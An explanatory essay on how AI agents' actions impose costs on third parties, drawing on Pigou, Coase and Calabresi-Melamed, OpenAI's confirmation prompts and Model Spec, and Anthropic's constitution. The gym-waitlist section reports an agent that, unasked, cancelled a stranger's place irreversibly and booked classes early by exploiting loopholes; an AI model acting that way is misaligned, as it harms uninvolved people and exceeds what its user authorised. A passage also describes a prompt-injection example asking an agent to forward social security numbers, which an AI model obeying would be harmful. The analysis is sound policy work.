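# When an AI agent's actions cost other people: who pays and who is asked

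## How an agent's action can cost people who never agreed to it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending a message, buying a product or booking a table. By the end of 2026, agents were ordinary consumer products. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI was opening its agents, called Dots, to more users. Dots can complete tasks on a person's computer on their own initiative. Some consumers in CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* say agents simplify their lives and save them money.

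The delegating user is the person who gives the agent its task. (The law of agency, the body of rules about people who act for others, calls this person the principal.) Usually the agent asks only this user for permission, by pausing before an action to show a confirmation prompt. But the action can also affect other people, such as the recipient of an email or someone who might have had the place that the agent booked.

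A third party is anyone affected by the agent's action who did not give it the task. A counterparty is a third party who deals with the agent directly, like a plumber who opens an emailed request for a quote and spends ten minutes pricing the job. A bystander is a third party who never deals with the agent. If an agent books a restaurant's last Saturday table at one minute past midnight, the couple who call at nine in the morning are bystanders, and they will probably never learn why the restaurant was full. Other third parties depend on a shared resource, which is something that many people draw on and can overuse. When several hundred agents reload a town's tennis-court booking page every few seconds, the page slows down for everybody, though each agent adds only a little to the delay.

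An agent can harm other people in these ways without malfunctioning. Each of these agents did what its user wanted, and each user would have approved the step.

That approval cannot settle the matter for anyone else. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that the person who gives permission is often not the person who later needs a remedy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent governs an action's effects on bystanders who never interacted with the agent. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that agency law deals with whether a third party knows that there is a principal, because the third party needs to know this to decide whether to do business with that principal. This helps a counterparty such as the plumber, but not the couple without a table, because nobody offered them any business to decline.

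### A hundred quotes for one kitchen

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it and that the chooser does not pay or receive. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call the kind that agents produce an "externality of action". The classic description is much older. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the English economist Arthur Pigou described a person A who, while serving a paying customer B, incidentally does other people a service or a disservice for which nobody can collect payment. For example, factory smoke dirties the neighbors' washing, and one landowner's game preserve sends rabbits onto the next farm. Benefits can spill over too, as when a lamp at a private door also lights the street. People who weigh only their own costs and returns will therefore do too much of what harms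 others and too little of what helps them.

An invented example with round numbers shows how far this can go once software does the asking. A user wants a kitchen painted and tells an agent to collect quotes. Each further quote improves the chance of a low price, but by less and less: the nth quote saves the user 30/n dollars, so 30 dollars for the first, 15 for the second and 3 for the tenth. Each request costs the user 0.30 dollars in fees and costs the painter who answers it 3 dollars of working time. After N quotes the user has gained, in dollars,

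$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{30}{n}-0.30N$$

and it pays to go on for as long as 30/n is at least 0.30, which means up to the hundredth quote.

| Quotes | User's gain (dollars) | Painters' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, by phone | 31 | 9 | 22 |
| 9, by agent | 82 | 27 | 55 |
| 39, by agent | 116 | 117 | −1 |
| 100, by agent | 126 | 300 | −174 |

In the phone row, each call is assumed to take 8 dollars' worth of the user's time, so the user stops after three. That effort used to protect painters by accident, and the agent removes it. Removing it can help, since nine quotes by agent leave people better off overall than three by phone. But between the ninth quote and the hundredth, the user gains only about another 43 dollars, while the painters lose another 273.

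The table's totals may be too high because they count the whole saving as a real gain. That is right if the agent finds a firm that can do the work at lower cost. If a firm instead accepts a smaller margin, that part of the saving is only a transfer from the painter to the user.

If the agent asks the user to confirm every request, the user compares 30/n with 0.30, finds that none of the first 100 requests loses them money, and approves them all. The painters still lose 300 dollars, and the total is still about minus 174 dollars. A prompt could reduce the number of requests in two indirect ways. A user who valued the attention each prompt takes at 20 cents would stop at 60 quotes, though this annoyance would raise no money, as a tax would. A user with some sympathy for painters might also stop sooner, but one who valued a painter's dollar at ten cents would still send 50 requests.

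### Pigou: charge whoever causes the cost

Pigou explained that a landlord and a tenant can rewrite their lease to give the tenant a reason to look after the land, but no change to a contract between two parties helps a neighbor who is outside it. A confirmation prompt has the same limit, because it is an arrangement between a user and the company that supplies the agent. The State, however, can tax the activity. Pigou mentions the British petrol duty and motor-car license, which raised money from drivers to spend on the roads they wore out.

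Suppose the user must pay 3 dollars per request on top of the 30 cents. The ninth quote saves 3.33 dollars, slightly more than the 3.30 it costs, but the tenth saves only 3.00, so the user stops at nine. The total is then about 55 dollars, the highest that any number of quotes can produce at these costs. That total is the same whoever receives the 27 dollars in charges, but the painters break even if the money goes to them and lose 27 dollars if it goes to the treasury.

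The weak point is that somebody has to know the figure of 3 dollars. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) make a case for taxing AI's external costs, but they also warn that these costs can be hard to measure and that the taxes can fall on the wrong people. They doubt that taxes suit harms to rights, such as lost privacy, at all. One of their main examples is the electricity and water that data centers use, which utilities already meter, whereas nobody measures the time a painter spends on an email.

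It also matters where the charge lands. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that use their customers' accounts on online platforms, includes a cost to the platform and to third parties (from fraud, privacy leaks or system load, for example) of

$$K(i_A)=\frac{\rho_0}{1+\rho_1 i_A}$$

Here i_A is the investment on the agent's side, ρ₀ is the baseline risk and ρ₁ measures how effectively the investment reduces it. The model subtracts K from the value that user, agent and platform create together. A developer who shares in that value but bears none of K therefore has too little reason to invest. In the kitchen example, the developer might have the agent attach photographs and measurements, so that each quote takes only 1 dollar of a painter's time. If the charge were then 1 dollar, the user would collect 23 quotes, and the total would rise from 55 dollars to about 82. A user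 cannot easily make that improvement, which is an argument for charging the developer.

### Coase: let the parties bargain

The economist Ronald Coase thought this approach started from the wrong question. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he described a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Stopping the machines would spare the doctor but harm the confectioner, so he argued that harm is reciprocal and the task is "to avoid the more serious harm". By that standard, banning automated requests for quotes would also be a mistake, because the first nine benefit the user more than they harm the painters.

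Coase then makes his famous argument, using the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat crops that sell for 1 dollar a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so the third steer does 3 dollars of damage a year. If the rancher is liable, he must pay the farmer 3 dollars in compensation to keep that steer. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to 3 dollars to get rid of it, which he gives up by keeping it. In both cases the rancher keeps the third steer only if it brings in more than 3 dollars above its other costs. Coase concluded that as long as bargaining is free, the herd is the same size under either rule, and the law affects only who ends up richer.

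The kitchen example has the same result if the user and the painters can bargain at no cost. The tenth request would bring the user 2.70 dollars after fees and cost a painter 3, so both gain if the painter pays the user 2.85 not to make it. The ninth would bring the user 3.03, and no painter will pay that much to avoid a 3-dollar cost. Requests therefore stop at nine without any charge or prohibition. Many people would question the fairness of painters paying the user for quiet, but nine is still the right number of requests.

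Coase acknowledged that bargaining is itself costly, because someone has to find the other party, explain the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. At most 3 dollars are at stake in each painter's case, and a few minutes of haggling would use that up. The fifty-seventh painter doesn't know the user exists until the request arrives, and by then the painter has already borne part of the cost. Bargaining is even harder for bystanders such as the couple without a table, who have no idea whom to bargain with. Where many people each suffer a little, as with smoke or a slow booking page, Coase accepted that government regulation might do better than the market. He also thought that doing nothing would often be best, since regulation has costs of its own.

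One of the difficulties that Coase set aside looks more serious with software. He conceded that a rancher might enlarge the herd to extract a bigger payment from the farmer, but treated this as a maneuver before the deal that would not change the long-run outcome. Extra emails, however, are much less expensive than extra steers. If painters paid to be left alone, anyone with an agent could demand payment by threatening to send them requests. AI agents might one day make bargaining much cheaper, but that would not remove this problem.

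### Calabresi and Melamed: who must agree, and who must only be paid

If bargaining often fails, the law's starting point matters a great deal. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) divides that starting point into two decisions. A legal system must first choose who holds an entitlement, such as the neighbor who wants to make noise or the one who wants silence. It must then choose how to protect that entitlement.

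Under a property rule, anyone who wants an entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it without asking if they pay a value that a court or another public body sets. An inalienability rule forbids its sale even when buyer and seller are willing.

Their main example of a property rule going wrong is a tract of land called Guidacres, with 1,000 owners of one parcel each. Every owner values the parcel at 8,000 dollars, or 8 million in all. The 100,000 people of the nearby town would pay 100 dollars each, or 10 million in all, to turn the land into a park. The park is worth more to the town than the land is to its owners, but the sale may still fail because each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra 2 million. It can also fail if enough of the townspeople pretend not to care about parks and leave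 the others to pay. A liability rule (here, compulsory purchase at a set price) avoids both problems, but the set price may be too low. An owner who asks for 12,000 dollars may be bluffing, or may love the place. Accidents are another reason for the law to use liability rules, since no driver can negotiate beforehand with everyone the car might hit.

In the kitchen example, a property rule would let the agent approach only painters who had agreed to give quotes, and it would have to pay each painter's chosen price for one. A liability rule would let it approach anyone, but it would owe each of them 3 dollars. An inalienability rule would ban the requests, and even willing painters could not waive the ban. Calabresi and Melamed saw a case for such rules where the harm to outsiders clearly exceeds the gain, or where nobody can put an acceptable price on the harm, and neither is true of asking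 for a quote.

The property rule works better here than at Guidacres because the user does not need any particular painter. If one asks too much, the agent can drop them and keep searching. A holdout can block an action that needs everyone's agreement at once, as actions affecting a shared resource usually do. This suggests requiring consent from counterparties, where the user can go elsewhere, and using a charge or a general limit for the tennis-court page. Neither approach suits bystanders very well, since it is often impossible to say who they are.

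### Six kinds of say

Third-party voice means any say an affected outsider has in an agent's action. It comes in six forms, ordered roughly from the least control over the action to the most.

| Form of voice | What the affected person gets | In the kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Knowledge of the action | The painter learns that an agent sent the request, and for whom |
| Challenge afterwards | A review, and perhaps a repair | The painter can complain to a company that has to answer |
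| Compensation | Money, but no power to stop the action | The painter receives 3 dollars per quote |
| Right to object (opt-out) | The action is allowed until the person objects | The painter can join a do-not-ask list |
| Prior consent (opt-in) | The action is forbidden until the person agrees | The agent may write only to painters who have signed up |
| Veto | One refusal stops the action for everybody | A single painter can end the whole search |

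Compensation is hard to place on the ladder, because a painter might well prefer 3 dollars to a place on a list. Compensation is what a liability rule provides. Prior consent and veto are both property rules, but they differ in how much one person's refusal can block.

Some of the other rungs depend on the lower ones. A person who never hears of an action cannot challenge it or claim money for it. Public documentation for agents seldom shows a working way to challenge an action, which lawyers and designers call contestability. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents and similar systems. Thirty clearly showed effects on third parties, but only one clearly showed a way to challenge an action and have it reviewed, and that one was a general work on contestable AI design that did not describe a running agent. The gap is wide, although a single researcher did the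 main coding, the sample was chosen for its detail, and companies may have complaint procedures that they do not publish.

Most of these forms are much older than computers, and several appear in the land law that Pigou reviewed. Under an Irish act of 1906, a town tenant who planned an improvement had to notify the landlord. If the landlord objected, the county court decided, as a neutral party, whether the improvement was reasonable, so an objection alone did not stop the work. A farm act of the same year let tenants depart from local cropping customs, and even from their contracts, as long as they protected the land, and it let the landlord recover damages if the land suffered. Tenants needed the landlord's consent for certain other improvements.

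Pigou also described a case in which a veto was overridden. In 1910 the Board of Trade, a British ministry, allowed an electric lighting scheme to go ahead without the consent of the town corporation of Ardrossan in Scotland. The Board's policy was that competition with a gas undertaking, even one owned by a local authority, was not a good enough reason to refuse. Pigou agreed, because when prices fall, customers gain whatever the old producers lose. But nobody saves what the neighbors lose from smoke. The 3 dollars of a painter's wasted time are also a loss that nobody gains from, whereas when a job goes to a cheaper painter, the customer saves money. A veto would protect the painter against both losses, including the one that benefits the customer.

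## Confirmation prompts: what ChatGPT agent asks, and whom

A confirmation prompt lets only the user veto the agent's next step. Whether it also protects other people depends on when the agent stops to ask and whether the user has a reason to refuse. OpenAI documented both points in some detail for ChatGPT agent, an early product that could browse websites, fill in forms, run code and read files the user had connected. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI released with the product that July, describes the prompts and gives test results for them. The product is no longer current, and its figures may not hold for newer agents such as Dots.

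### From the request to the pause

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT agent to book a table for Saturday night, and the restaurant has one left. The agent can search and read the booking page without asking the user, because reading changes nothing. OpenAI trained it to ask before it finalizes an action that affects the state of the world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email, and submitting the booking form would presumably count. So the agent fills in the form and stops to ask the user, who can check its work, correct a mistake such as the wrong date, redirect the agent, or approve or refuse the booking. The user's decision also determines whether the table is still free for a couple who call in the morning.

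On sensitive sites, such as email or banking sites, the user also had to keep watching the agent. A feature called Watch Mode halted the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse some requests, so these should never lead to a confirmation prompt. The table lists them beside the actions that a user could approve.

| What the agent is about to do | Can the user allow it? | How often it asked or refused as intended |
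|---|---|---|
| Any action that calls for confirmation | Yes | 91.0% |
| Complete a financial transaction | Yes | 100.0% |
| Change permissions, for example on a shared document | Yes | 100.0% |
| Send a high-stakes message | Yes | 99.9% |
| Make a high-stakes financial move, such as an account transfer | No | 89.0% |
| Gamble, or do something similar | No | 97.0% |
| Invade someone's privacy | No | 98.5% |

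The last row is meant to protect people other than the user. The agent should not look for personal data that people strongly expect to remain private, even if the user wants it to. In all ten manual tests, it also refused to use highly sensitive personal data to make decisions about matters like housing, jobs or credit. So OpenAI considered third parties and chose a ban for a few serious harms. For the user, this works like Calabresi and Melamed's inalienability rule. Smaller harms, such as ten wasted minutes for a painter or a lost table, fall in the rows where the user decides.

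### What the 91 percent measures

OpenAI calls its main figure confirmation recall:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{relevant actions before which the agent asked}}{\text{all relevant actions}}$$

ChatGPT agent's 91.0% is about the same as the 90.8% and 92.1% scored by two versions of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent. OpenAI considers the figure an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. Taken at face value, it would be a little worrying. If misses were independent, an agent that took ten such actions in one task would ask before all ten only 39% of the time (0.91^10 ≈ 0.39). At 99.9%, it would do so 99% of the time. The results for payments, permissions and important messages are therefore the reassuring ones, although OpenAI does not explain whose stakes make a message "high-stakes".

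Recall does not penalize unnecessary prompts, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be too tedious to use. Recall also does not measure what happens after a prompt appears, such as whether the user reads it.

More importantly for third parties, OpenAI introduced the prompts to deal with two problems, and in both the agent does something its user doesn't want. One is a mistake, like buying the wrong product. The other is prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a web page or other content. Prompts can help outsiders in these cases too. A user who notices that an email has the wrong address can keep it from confusing a stranger, and one who notices that the agent is about to write to every contact in the address book can stop it.

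The restaurant booking involves neither problem. It would count as a success on OpenAI's test, as it would if the agent had taken somebody else's place on a gym's waiting list.

### OpenAI's written rules on "non-users"

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) covers agents at length. OpenAI considered it impractical for a model to ask about every step, so the spec requires a "scope of autonomy" that the model and the user both understand. The scope defines which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business trip to London. The model proposes dates, a hotel near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and it can book the whole trip after the user approves once.

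OpenAI suggested storing the scope as a record with fields for the permitted tools, any constraints on them, the latest time, the maximum cost and free-text details. In the London example, the cost is the user's money. A considerate user could write "don't take the last table anywhere" in the free text, but no field is specifically for effects on other people.

The rules on side effects do mention outsiders. Within the agreed scope, the model should keep its actions proportionate to the objective and favor approaches that are "minimally disruptive — to the user, as well as non-users". This protects outsiders, since an agent that followed it would not reload the tennis-court page every few seconds if once a minute was enough. But the user chooses the objective, and the objective determines what is proportionate. Nine emails to painters may well be enough to find a fair price for a kitchen,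 but if the user asks for a hundred quotes, a hundred emails are proportionate. OpenAI also told the model to avoid "bad surprises", by which it meant lasting bad outcomes that the *user* might not have intended, so this rule does not cover the ninety-one unnecessary emails if the user ordered them.

A painter might write "No automated requests, please" on their website. OpenAI ranked instructions by their source, with its own fixed rules at the top and developers and users below them. Text from web pages and tools has no authority unless someone higher up grants it some, because a model that obeyed any text it came across would be dangerous. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes into the chat an article on productivity that ends with an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security numbers) and forward whatever turns up to a stranger. The painter's objection also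 reaches the model as text it comes across, so it has the same rank as that instruction.

The agent can still take the painter's request into account. OpenAI also wanted the model to consider the plausible preferences of third parties when interpreting instructions, so the agent could reasonably skip that firm unless the user has said otherwise. If the user says "write to all of them anyway", that instruction overrides the painter's request, unless a higher rule, such as a legal one, prevents it. A request to be left alone is usually much safer to obey than a request to send something, so OpenAI could give the first kind more weight without helping thieves. But shops might then abuse the rule by asking agents not to look at competitors' prices, and someone would have to decide which requests count.

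### The 2026 revision

OpenAI revised the Spec again on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version is based on five values, including care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, and that OpenAI expanded its guidance on side effects.

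OpenAI also made a change in the opposite direction, moving the principle on side effects from "root" level, which nobody can override, to "user" level, which a user can override by saying so. Mowshowitz (2026), who noticed this in the changelog, regretted it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, but also passed on an assessment from Opus, an AI model, that it makes no practical difference because of what users could already do.

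That seems right for most users, who will never write such an instruction. It may be wrong for the user who tells an agent to reload the booking page as fast as possible and ignore the other players. Under the 2025 text, that instruction conflicted with a rule that no user could set aside, at least on paper. Under the new text, the instruction prevails unless it crosses one of the few remaining firm limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes most of the rules as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

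OpenAI has a serious argument for giving users this much control. It explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Few people would want one company to do that. The argument is strongest when the dispute is about what a user may read or write, as in OpenAI's example of a business plan for a tobacco company. It is weaker when the agent acts on someone who never chose to deal with it. An agent that follows the user's instruction in that case is also taking a side, and how much loyalty it owes its user is itself a moral question.

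None of these rules is a guarantee. OpenAI calls the Spec a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of what its models do, and notes that it covers the model and not the whole product. Monitoring and usage policies are outside the Spec, and some protections for outsiders may be too. For instance, under the 2025 system card, users may not bypass OpenAI's rate limits, which cap how much anyone can use a service.

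Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addresses consent more explicitly in its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The constitution distinguishes the people Claude acts for from everyone else it encounters during a task. Claude should treat instructions from the second group as information, not orders, much as OpenAI's models should, but it should still treat those people decently and not harm or deceive them on a user's behalf. When Claude weighs whether to help with something risky, one factor is whether the harm would fall only on people who have consented to it. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's reliance on rules with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference may be small for the painter, because Claude should take consent into account but the constitution does not oblige it to ask for it.

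### How rare a documented pause is

OpenAI's account of its prompts is more precise than most. In their review of 63 public documents, Shi and DiFranzo also checked whether each showed where an agent pauses. They counted a pause as clear only if it came before a consequential action and the document plainly described its timing and the type of action. They counted a general promise of "a human in the loop" as partial.

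| What they looked for | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| A pause before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effect | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to challenge the action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(For the pause and the repair, one document each was not applicable.)

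The strict standard accounts for some of the gap. If partial cases count, 46 documents mention some kind of pause and 29 some kind of challenge, compared with 6 and 1 under the strict standard. But a partial mention does little to help an affected person, who needs to know where to complain and who will read the complaint.

The mix of documents also matters. Forty-six of the 63 were research papers, and none of these clearly showed a complaints procedure, but a paper that introduces a new coding agent has no particular reason to describe one. The other 17 were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks, where readers might hope to find more. Only one of these clearly showed a pause, and only one clearly showed a way to challenge an action.

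Shi and DiFranzo report no results from a second coder, so a different reader might move quite a few documents between "partial" and "unclear". As a rough check, they searched the texts for keywords. Terms for tools, actions and records had an average hit rate of 0.49, compared with 0.11 for terms such as "rollback" and "appeal". This is consistent with their coding, but a keyword search cannot show whether an appeal route works. Because of how they chose the documents, the counts also don't show how common these features are among agents in general.

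### Would more prompts help?

Only six of the 63 documents clearly show a pause, but Shi and DiFranzo advise against fixing this by making agents ask more often, because constant requests for approval can lead to habit, fatigue and consent in name only. OpenAI also warned in its 2025 Spec that a scope so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything.

The support for this comes mostly from older work on people who use automated advice. Shi and DiFranzo cite 2021 research by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that people may accept an AI's recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. They also conclude from it that an interruption helps only if it makes people think rather than just click again. People might be more careful with an agent's prompt than with a recommendation, because something happens in the world after they click.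 Shi and DiFranzo call for experiments that vary the timing and content of prompts and measure consent fatigue, so they evidently don't consider the matter settled for agents.

Even without laziness, though, too many prompts make it sensible not to read them. Let p be the chance that a prompt contains a mistake, L the loss to the user if it goes through, and c the cost of reading properly. It pays the user to read only if

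$$pL>c$$

Suppose one prompt in 200 hides a mistake that would cost the user 40 dollars. Reading a prompt is then worth 20 cents on average. If reading takes 30 seconds and the user values time at 30 dollars an hour, it costs 25 cents, so the user does better to click yes without reading. Now suppose the agent asks only before the riskiest tenth of its actions, and all the mistakes are among them. One prompt in 20 then hides a mistake, and reading each one is worth 2 dollars, so the user has a good reason to read the prompts.

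Fewer, better-placed prompts would therefore protect users more. They would do much less for strangers, because L excludes their losses no matter how rarely the agent asks.

Shi and DiFranzo want agents to pause for confirmation before steps that are consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when an action affects people other than the user. They also want the prompt to show the action's exact effect. For an airline booking, it should list the travelers affected as well as the price. By the same logic, ChatGPT agent's prompt could have included "this is the last table". Many users would still book it, which is reasonable because someone will get the table anyway. The extra line would do more good where the user gives up little by being considerate, for example by canceling a spare reservation that the agent made as a backup.

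Another of their proposals doesn't involve the user. An affected person should be able to learn what the agent did that involved them, who authorized it, which organization is responsible for it, and how to get it corrected. For the painter, this could be two lines at the foot of the email, which would add almost no burden because the email is coming anyway. Asking the painter's permission in a separate message first would be worse, because reading and answering it would take up some of the time that asking permission is meant to protect. If there were a list of firms that welcome automated requests, the agent could check it without disturbing anyone.

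Nobody can email the couple without a table, because nobody knows who they are until they call. The restaurant could partly protect them by keeping a few tables for people who phone, and it has a reason to if it values them as customers. It can decide this once for every agent that visits its booking page, whereas a confirmation prompt leaves the decision to each user.

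## A gym waiting list and ticket bots: places taken from other customers

A business's rule for sharing out places fairly doesn't protect customers if an agent can get around it. An agent apparently got around such a rule at an Australian gym in April 2026. The public learned of it in August, when the broadcaster ABC described it as possibly the country's first known autonomous cyberattack.

The user was Andrew Bird of Melbourne, who runs an AI company, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report. He was tired of competing for places in popular classes, so he gave the task to an agent he had set up with OpenClaw, free software that connects an AI model to tools such as email and takes instructions over WhatsApp. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

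The agent found that it could book classes months before the gym meant to open them. Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) reports that he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the booking software let one customer cancel another's reservation. It said it had tried this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, so Bird had "moved from #4 to #3 already".

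Bird told the agent to reverse the change, but it couldn't. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the software did check who was booking or joining a list, so the agent could take a stranger off the list but not put them back. The stranger would have to rejoin at the end. Bird then had the agent write to the software company about the flaw.

Nearly everything known about the removal comes from the agent's own messages, and an agent can be wrong about what it has done. The software company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, notes that many readers doubted the story because Bird's business sells AI. But Bird described the same flaw in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* months before the press took an interest, and wrote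 only that the agent *could* cancel other members' places. Bird later deleted the post and declined a BBC interview, which would be odd for someone seeking publicity.

### What the user requested and what the agent added

Accounts differ on whether the agent removed the stranger before or after Bird asked about moving up. The Next Web puts the removal before the question, while TechSpot, Information Age and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* put it after. The "already" in the agent's message fits either version. If the removal came first, the agent took a stranger's place when Bird had asked only for bookings; if not, Bird had at least asked for something that would move other people down the list.

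The security researcher Florian Roth takes the second view. According to The Next Web, he argues that Bird asked to be moved to first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to do that.

Roth has a point, because moving one person up a waiting list sets someone else back unless somebody drops out by choice. Suppose four people are waiting. The chance that at least one place opens up is 80%, at least two 55%, at least three 30%, and four 15%. The table shows each person's chance of getting into the class.

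| Person | Before | Agent removes the first person, who rejoins at the back | Bird jumps to the front | Bird and the first person swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 15% | 55% | 15% |
| Second | 55% | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Third | 30% | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Bird | 15% | 30% | 80% | 80% |

Every column adds up to 180, because reordering the list creates no new places. When the agent removes the first person, that person loses 65 percentage points and Bird gains 15. The other 50 go to two people who asked for nothing. These figures optimistically assume that the removed person rejoins at once. The Next Web found no sign that anybody had told this person about the removal, so they may well have lost all 80 points.

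People often ask a receptionist whether they can move up a waiting list, without meaning that someone else should lose their place. The receptionist knows the rules and can say no. Bird asked a similar question of an agent that could act on it, and if the question did come first, the agent treated it as a task.

The agent alone chose to experiment on a real person's place, without asking and before it knew whether it could restore the place. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* quotes an apology in which the agent wrote that it should have used "a dry-run approach rather than a live call". A dry run would have left the stranger's place alone, at least until Bird approved a live call.

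The early bookings have attracted less attention than the removal, but each one also took a place that another member could have booked when the gym opened the class. Bird had asked the agent for bookings but had not asked it to ignore the gym's calendar.

### Whom the agent could have asked

The agent could most easily have asked Bird. He says he never meant to cancel anyone's place, and he tried to undo it, so he would probably have stopped the agent if he had seen a prompt reading "this will remove another member, and I may not be able to put them back". Unlike a user who is offered the last restaurant table, Bird had a reason to refuse, because few people want to take a stranger's place in a Pilates class unfairly. But the prompt would not have protected the other member from a less scrupulous user, who would have pressed yes.

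The gym was a better party to ask. It had set up the waiting list, knew who was on it, and could answer for all of them at once. It presumably would have refused to remove one paying customer at another's request. It was also the only party that could speak for the members who lost places to the early bookings, since those members could not yet know they would be affected. An agent that kept to the published booking rules would not have needed to ask, because the gym had already given its answer in those rules.

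Asking the stranger makes sense only for a swap. The last column of the table shows that a swap between first and fourth leaves everybody else where they were, so nobody else needs to agree. If the stranger values the class at 20 dollars, giving up 65 percentage points of their chance of getting in costs them 13 dollars. If Bird values it at 40 dollars, he gains 26. Any payment between 13 and 26 dollars leaves both better off, which is the kind of bargain Coase had in mind. The gym could forward the offer without revealing anyone's name, and only to members who had agreed to receive such offers.

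But if the gym allows paid swaps and a place near the front is worth 13 dollars, people with agents will join every waiting list in order to sell their places. The gym could allow swaps but forbid payment, which seems about right for a Pilates class because only people who don't much mind waiting would accept.

### Official advice and liability

The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, responded the day after the ABC's report. ASD (2026) noted that Bird had not explicitly approved the removal and called the behavior specification gaming, which means achieving a stated goal through a loophole the user did not intend. It advised people to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a human approve and monitor what they do, particularly where other users or outside services may be involved. It also told organizations that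 run online services to check who their users are and look for weaknesses in their software.

The advice takes other users into account, but it still leaves approval to the user who delegated the task. The term "low-risk" might not have deterred Bird either, because booking a gym class looks like an ideal low-risk task to the person who wants the class.

It is unclear who would have to compensate the stranger. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer at the Australian firm Thomsons, told the ABC that software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. He said the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model or even the operator of the faulty booking system could be. The answer depends largely on what the user authorized and which risks anyone could reasonably have foreseen. Australia has no dedicated AI statute, according to Thomsons' *agency reimagined liability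 in an era of agentic ai*, so courts would have to apply older law such as negligence. An organization may be liable in negligence if it owed the injured person a duty of care and could have reduced a foreseeable harm through better design, testing or supervision. The law professor Jeannie Paterson argues that whoever deploys an agent can be responsible for foreseeable but unintended harm, according to a summary in AInauten's *AI agents aren't legally responsible for any harm that they cause*.

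What users can be expected to foresee changes with the news. In April, a user could plausibly have said that nobody expects a booking assistant to hack a gym, but that excuse has been weaker since August.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) uses the gym case to introduce a wider dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. The choice matters a lot for large losses, but the stranger lost an 80% chance of a class worth perhaps $20, which is an expected loss of $16. Few people would sue over that amount, and the stranger doesn't know what happened. A liability rule could still influence companies if a regulator or the gym brought the claim, since either might combine many small losses.

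### Speed without hacking

The Next Web reports that after the incident, the journalist Graham Barlow began adding an instruction to his own prompts for the agent to do only what a normal customer could do on the site, and to check with him before doing anything that can't be undone. That instruction would probably have prevented both the removal and the early bookings. It would not stop an agent from taking the last place one second after booking opens, because any member is allowed to do that, even though members are slower.

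Lawmakers first met this problem with concert tickets. In 2016, the United States Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, mainly to stop brokers from using software to buy up tickets for resale. It prohibits bypassing a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or posted rules on the order of buying. It also prohibits anyone who took part in the bypassing, or knew or should have known about it, from selling the resulting tickets. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and state attorneys general can bring cases under the Act, but it doesn't give fans who missed out a right to sue.

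The FTC brought its first cases under the Act in 2021, against three New York brokers, and settled them. In August 2025, it sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland. The complaint alleges that over about 14 months the company and its affiliates bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster for nearly 57 million dollars and resold some of them for about 64 million. They allegedly bought 2,280 tickets for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour for about 745,000 dollars and sold them for about 1.96 million. By those figures, fans paid the broker an average of 861 dollars per ticket, 534 dollars more than the 327 it had paid.

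For one of the Las Vegas concerts, the FTC counted 273 tickets bought through 49 accounts, an average of about 5.6 per account, which is within the limit of six. The company denies using bots and had already sued the FTC over its investigation. The denial may not decide the case, because the Act's central prohibition is on getting around controls, which a person with 49 accounts could do by hand, and it does not mention bots or speed.

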